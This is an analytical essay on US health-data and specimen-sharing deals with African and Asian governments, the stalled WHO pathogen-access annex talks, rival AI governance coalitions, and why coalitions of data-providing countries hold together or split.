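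In October 2026 the Union's member states validated a separate framework for health data, which the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the Union's public health agency, had developed through consultations since 2025. The agency's announcement, allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), describes a "federated approach" in which countries share information across borders while keeping oversight of their own systems. "Federated" here refers to how the databases connect, and the approach needn't involve federated learning.

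Two other projects could help countries apply such rules. In August the WHO launched a data hub for 47 African countries, whose governments keep control of their national data (allAfrica, *WHO Launches Africa Health Data Hub for 47 Countries*, 2026). In November Africa CDC set up a group of lawyers, researchers and health officials to help governments remove legal obstacles to emergency responses (allAfrica, *Africa CDC Launches Health Law and Preparedness Consortium*, 2026). Ministries negotiating with American lawyers could benefit from such help, although contract negotiation is not the group's stated purpose.

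Africa CDC still has to finalise the health data framework, and it expects the African Union to consider it in 2027. Member states would then have to implement it. The framework will therefore come too late to shape the agreements most governments have already signed, but it could give them a common position when the current round of American health funding ends in 2030.

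## Effects on international coalitions for AI governance

Critics expect the deals to weaken joint bargaining, tie trade partners to American rules, and push resentful governments towards China. The prediction about joint bargaining is the easiest to check. Since July 2025, African governments have been negotiating as a group at the WHO over pathogen samples and genetic sequences, while many of them have signed separate agreements with the United States on the same material.

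### The WHO's proposed system

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, on 20 May 2025, without the United States. The treaty lacks an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, says countries can sign the treaty only after they adopt the annex. At least 60 must then join before it takes effect, which could take years, according to *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025).

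Under the main benefit already set out in the treaty, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their output of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. A company that made a billion doses would therefore aim to provide 200 million, at least 100 million of them free.

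The annex has to settle how samples reach manufacturers and what manufacturers sign. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports for Third World Network, an advocacy group that backs developing countries' positions. He found that negotiators were converging in September on this sequence:

1. A country that detects a dangerous pathogen identifies it and assesses the risk.
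2. The country notifies the WHO.
3. Authorised laboratories or databases make the samples and sequences available.
4. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier.

Governments had not agreed whether any of this would be legally required. Many developed countries want to be notified within 24 hours after a new virus is identified. Other governments want to assess the risk before they tell anyone, because a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger.

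Negotiators also disagree about outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens from these outbreaks without promising vaccines or drugs at that stage. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that his side could not accept a duty to share on those terms. The American specimen agreements cover new diseases that could cause an epidemic, so the United States has already obtained this kind of access from at least eleven countries, while other rich countries have not obtained it in Geneva.

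In July, African states and the EU proposed competing designs for sharing pathogen samples and data, which *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) compares. Under Africa's "federated" model, countries or regional centres keep the samples and data. To get access, a manufacturer must accept a data access agreement with them and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's "hybrid" model lets each country choose among three ways of giving access, under common rules. A slide deck on this model, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), states that no country will have to share openly, but doesn't specify whether users of the option it labels "red light" would need a data access agreement.

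The choice between open and contract-based access matters for AI because developers can train models on the sequences. If a company has to sign a contract before it sees any data, the contract can restrict training or require a share of products designed with the model. An open database cannot easily do either. Adding identifiers to the sequences wouldn't solve this problem, because designs from a model trained on thousands of sequences carry no identifier. The annex would have to require developers to declare what they trained on.

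The annex missed its deadline in May 2026, when the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, extended the talks by a year. After a two-week round in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Member states now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

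### Whether the American deals have split the providers

| | American specimen agreements | Proposed WHO system |
|---|---|---|
| When samples move | within five days of a US request | disputed |
| Who receives them | the US government, which may pass them to American organisations | manufacturers and researchers, through authorised laboratories |
| What the provider gets | priority after US domestic need, at a price | a target of 20 percent of output for the WHO, at least half of it free |
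| Status in December 2026 | at least eleven countries have signed | annex due in May 2027 |

Zimba counts around two dozen African countries with a new US health deal. At the WHO, Algeria speaks for 50 states, the 47 in the organisation's African region plus Egypt, Somalia and Sudan. About half of the group therefore had a deal with the US, but the group kept its position. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that in November Algeria repeated that access and benefits were inseparable and asked for a discussion of the federated model.

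*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in September Pakistan, Nepal and Guyana, each speaking for a regional group, also called for legally binding or standardised contracts. The EU opposes such contracts, and its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to.

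The deals did not cause the deadlock. Negotiators had been unable to agree since July 2025, five months before Kenya signed the first health MOU, and the main dispute is between developing countries and the EU.

Speeches are easy to make, however, and the deals may do their damage by giving vaccine makers less reason to sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker often needs only one good sample of a new virus, and if it gets that sample through the US government, it owes the WHO nothing. In November, Pakistan answered a similar argument about genetic sequences by saying that availability somewhere was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That is a good argument for a company that worries about lawsuits or needs later variants from other countries, but it probably wouldn't persuade a company to sign if it already has the virus in its laboratory.

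A country could also end up with conflicting promises. Under the federated model, it would release samples only to users who had signed, but its agreement with the United States obliges it to send them on request. Under the model text, it can't drop that duty alone while the MOU lasts. Zambia avoided this problem if its officials are right that the signed text requires no specimens. Negotiators evidently have an interest in the overlap. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, published the specimen passages from the US agreements with Nigeria and Zambia on 2 December, during a week of informal PABS talks, to help people following the talks.

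The separate deals have therefore done more to reduce what the African group can withhold than to weaken its unity. The first real test of this will be either an outbreak in a country that has signed with Washington or the final vote on the annex.

### The coalitions on offer

No AI coalition has a data-sharing system as developed as the one in the WHO drafts. Existing coalitions' statements about data are mostly vague, and some of the coalitions are closer to sales programmes than alliances.

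| Coalition | Members | What it asks or promises about data |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | none; foreign governments are customers | left to each contract |
| Pax Silica | the US and partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, the UK, the UAE and India | no demand for government records |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | at least 34 signatories, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia | a 2025 proposal to remove barriers to data flows |
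| UN panel and dialogue on AI | all UN member states can join the dialogue | discussion of open data; separate talks on sharing the benefits of data |
| African Union | 55 African states | data policy and health data frameworks, not binding |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members including Ethiopia and Indonesia | statements on digital sovereignty, not binding |

President Trump ordered the AI export programme in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, cloud services, models and applications for fields such as healthcare. The package also includes "data pipelines and labeling systems", so a supplier could handle the customer's records. The terms would depend on each contract, as they did with Huawei in Zimbabwe.

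Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, covers AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, on "aligned partners" building the AI ecosystem. All the partners in the table except the UAE and India are in the Visa Waiver Program, so they already face the American demand for biometric access. Washington made that demand through travel policy, not as a condition of joining Pax Silica.

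China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

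The World AI Cooperation Organization's data terms are unclear. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that the organization would remove barriers to the flow of talent and data, which could mean anything from joint research datasets to pressure against data localisation. The summary of the signed treaty in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers cooperation, safety and fairness but mentions no duty to share data. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance, published in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on building data centres and computing power worldwide. For a poor country, access through a Chinese-built data centre may matter more than the treaty's terms.

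The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI and an annual dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Neither collects records from states. A UN working group, which governments agreed to create in 2024, is considering common principles for data, including how to share its benefits. Of the three, this group comes closest to addressing the question raised by the health deals, but it can only make recommendations.

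Yew and colleagues note that the African Union's 2025 declaration on AI calls for computing infrastructure under African control. This suits the continent, whose developers are short of compute. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in 2025 that stressed each country's digital sovereignty. BRICS has no founding treaty and cannot make its members follow such statements.

### Trade clauses and rival pacts

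Indonesia is the clearest test of whether an American trade agreement keeps a partner out of other coalitions. It signed the ART in February 2026 and became a founding member of the Shanghai organisation five months later. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for Indonesia in Shanghai. His ministry had been defending the American agreement's data clauses.

Joining the Shanghai organisation would probably not have triggered the ART's clauses on other agreements, even if the ART had been in force. One clause covers digital trade deals and the other free trade and preferential economic agreements, whereas the Shanghai treaty, as the Chinese ministry describes it, creates an organisation and grants no trade preferences. If the organisation later wrote binding rules on data flows, Indonesia would have to communicate with Washington before signing any that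 endangered essential US interests.

A more likely case is the digital economy agreement that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has been negotiating since 2023. As ASEAN members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia would each have to judge whether a shared rule on data or source code harmed American interests. If it did, Malaysia and Cambodia would have to consult Washington.

The United States is not publicly known to have invoked these clauses. Its tariff decisions also show no sign of a penalty for joining the Chinese-led body. Pakistan signed in Shanghai on 16 July, and eight days later the United States gave it the lower of two new tariff rates. Vietnam signed on 31 July, and in November the United States was still offering it a lower tariff in return for a trade agreement.

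The nearest precedent is a Canadian trade dispute that did not involve data. The USMCA requires members to give notice before they negotiate a free trade agreement with a country such as China, and lets the others leave if one signs. In January 2026, after Canada and China agreed to lower some tariffs, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that Canada had no plans for a free trade agreement with China and pointed to its USMCA commitments. No member formally invoked the clause. The pressure on Canada came from the tariff threat, and the clause set a limit that Canada could say it had respected.

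The export-control clauses are narrower. American export rules already apply to American chips abroad, whatever coalition the host country belongs to. The ART's reporting duty would make it harder for a Chinese-led project in Indonesia to use those chips unnoticed.

The ordinary obligations in the agreements may restrict partners more than the clauses about rival pacts do. A future AI treaty might require members to make developers hand over model weights for safety testing before release. Indonesia could not easily join such a treaty if weights count as the proprietary knowledge that the ART protects, though it could more easily join one that only required testing through queries. A pact that required companies to process data at home would conflict with Indonesia's promise not to impose that requirement, at least in finance. These conflicts would arise whether the treaty was European, African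 or Chinese. The obligations would also limit the United States' options if it later wanted its partners to inspect models.

### Memberships and votes

The claim that resentment over data terms pushes countries toward China requires evidence that a country changed course after the terms appeared, and because of them. Countries have mostly joined several groups at once.

Ethiopia signed a US health MOU in December 2025 and the Shanghai agreement in July 2026. It had been a BRICS member since January 2024. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that its ministry attributed the Shanghai signature to its commitment to AI and digital partnerships, with no mention of American data demands. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025, more than a year before it signed the ART. The UAE and India are in both BRICS and Pax Silica. Brunei, a member of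 the Visa Waiver Program, also signed the Shanghai agreement.

Governments that objected most strongly to the health terms have not obviously changed sides. Zambia has since signed with the United States, and Ghana has resumed studying an American offer. Zimbabwe broke off talks, but it was already buying from Chinese technology companies, so closer ties with Beijing would be weak evidence that the data terms were the cause. Namibia, which rejected the American demands (Cullinan, 2026, *Namibia Rejects US Demands For Data And Pathogen-Sharing*), could provide a better test if its foreign policy changes over the next few years.

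In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. No African partner in the health deals voted against the panel, and neither did Malaysia or Cambodia, which had already signed trade agreements with the United States. The deals had therefore not led these countries to vote with the United States against the UN's role in AI governance. However, the vote is weak evidence of resentment over the deals, because US allies in Europe also supported the panel. About 70 countries did not vote, and some of them may have been avoiding a choice.

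So far, resentment over data access conditions has shown up mainly in demands for better terms, court cases and support for African frameworks. It could still affect alliances more slowly. A minister who remembers a threat to HIV funding may be less willing to accept even a good American proposal on AI safety, and that reluctance would not be visible in a coalition's membership list.

### The case for shared systems

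Shared data systems and common rules plausibly help governments cooperate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented, so that companies working across borders don't know which rules apply to them. It recommends deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules, and one of its lessons from other industries is that trust comes from verification. Google's philanthropic arm funded the study, and Google would benefit from consistent rules, but the argument doesn't depend on Google's interests, since a country that can check another's reports has less need to take its word.

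The influenza network is good evidence for this view. Laboratories have shared flu viruses through the WHO since 1952. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples because companies elsewhere could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts promising part of their pandemic output or other benefits. Sharing resumed, and the network, which had worked for decades without contracts, became more stable once providers knew what they would get back.

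By that standard, the American deals build less trust than a shared system could. Officials in Washington can log in to Ugandan systems, but Ugandans get no access to American records or to information about how contractors use the data. The draft EU framework is more balanced because border guards on both sides could send queries.

Cooperation on AI safety would also need different information. Governments checking an agreement on dangerous models would want to know who has large amounts of compute, what tests developers ran and which incidents occurred, none of which they could learn from malaria records. Practices from health data sharing, such as keeping access logs and admitting outside auditors, could carry over, but only if both sides follow them.

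### What data providers could demand together

A group of African or Southeast Asian governments would not need to agree on every detail of data law. It could adopt a few minimum terms for any outside government or company:

- publication of every agreement, including the companion texts;
- no training of AI models on the data without approval, with logs that auditors can inspect;
- automatic extension to every member of any better term that one member obtains;
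- notice to the other members before one of them negotiates alone.

The last of these uses the American device in the ART for the providers' benefit. Under the third, Kenya and Uganda would have had access to the terms that Zambia's officials describe as soon as Zambia signed.

The group's members could also pool what they get in return. If 20 countries each secured $200,000 a year for computing, they could keep roughly 230 AI chips running all year. That would support regional disease models, with each ministry keeping its own records. Small states have some practice in this kind of cooperation. Yew and colleagues describe an AI guide in which Singapore and Rwanda advise a forum of 108 small states to combine their demand and talent.

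Yew and colleagues also compare AI with oil. Foreign companies once held exclusive rights to produce oil in Middle Eastern countries, but by 1973 the producing countries had won more control and were coordinating their output. Data providers have less bargaining power than oil producers had, because an oil buyer must come back for more while a developer can keep using one copy of the data. Data from live systems and on new pathogens are exceptions.

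### Why such groups split

Suppose five neighbouring countries agree to refuse a clause that opens patient records. If all five refuse, the donor drops the clause, and each country values that at $30 million. If even one signs, the donor has the regional data it wants and concedes nothing to the others. The donor then offers $20 million extra to any country that signs now.

Suppose a government can accept $20 million or hold out for $30 million, which it receives only if its four neighbours also hold out. If it thinks each neighbour is 80 percent likely to hold out, the chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Holding out is then worth an expected $12.3 million, so the government takes the $20 million. It would hold out only if it were more than about 90 percent sure of each neighbour. The figures are invented, but they show how a group can fall apart even when all its members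 would prefer to stay together.

Secrecy makes it harder for countries to hold out together, because a government that can't see its neighbours' drafts has little reason to trust them. A shared fund would help if its members paid $15 million to any country that held out while another signed. In the example, holding out would then be worth about $21 million, slightly more than the donor's offer. But the fund would need money from governments that have just lost aid.

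Members also differ in how long they can do without the aid and in what else they can offer, such as copper. Some data providers are also data users. India spoke for Southeast Asia in the November pathogen talks, but the system its group supports would require India's vaccine manufacturers, which include some of the world's largest, to give up part of their output. European governments want tight limits on American searches of their police files, yet they oppose the contracts that African states want before companies can use pathogens. The cases differ, since a virus sequence isn't personal data, but in each negotiation governments tend to favour the rules that suit what they hold.

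When the Council asked member states to leave the biometric talks to the Commission, EU law gave that request some force. African groups lack this advantage, since the African Union has no comparable power over a health ministry. But funding under the American health MOUs ends in 2030 for every signatory, and that shared date is useful. When a whole group's agreements expire together, no member has a better deal to protect, and a donor can't use one country's signature to hurry the next unless it starts renewing agreements early.
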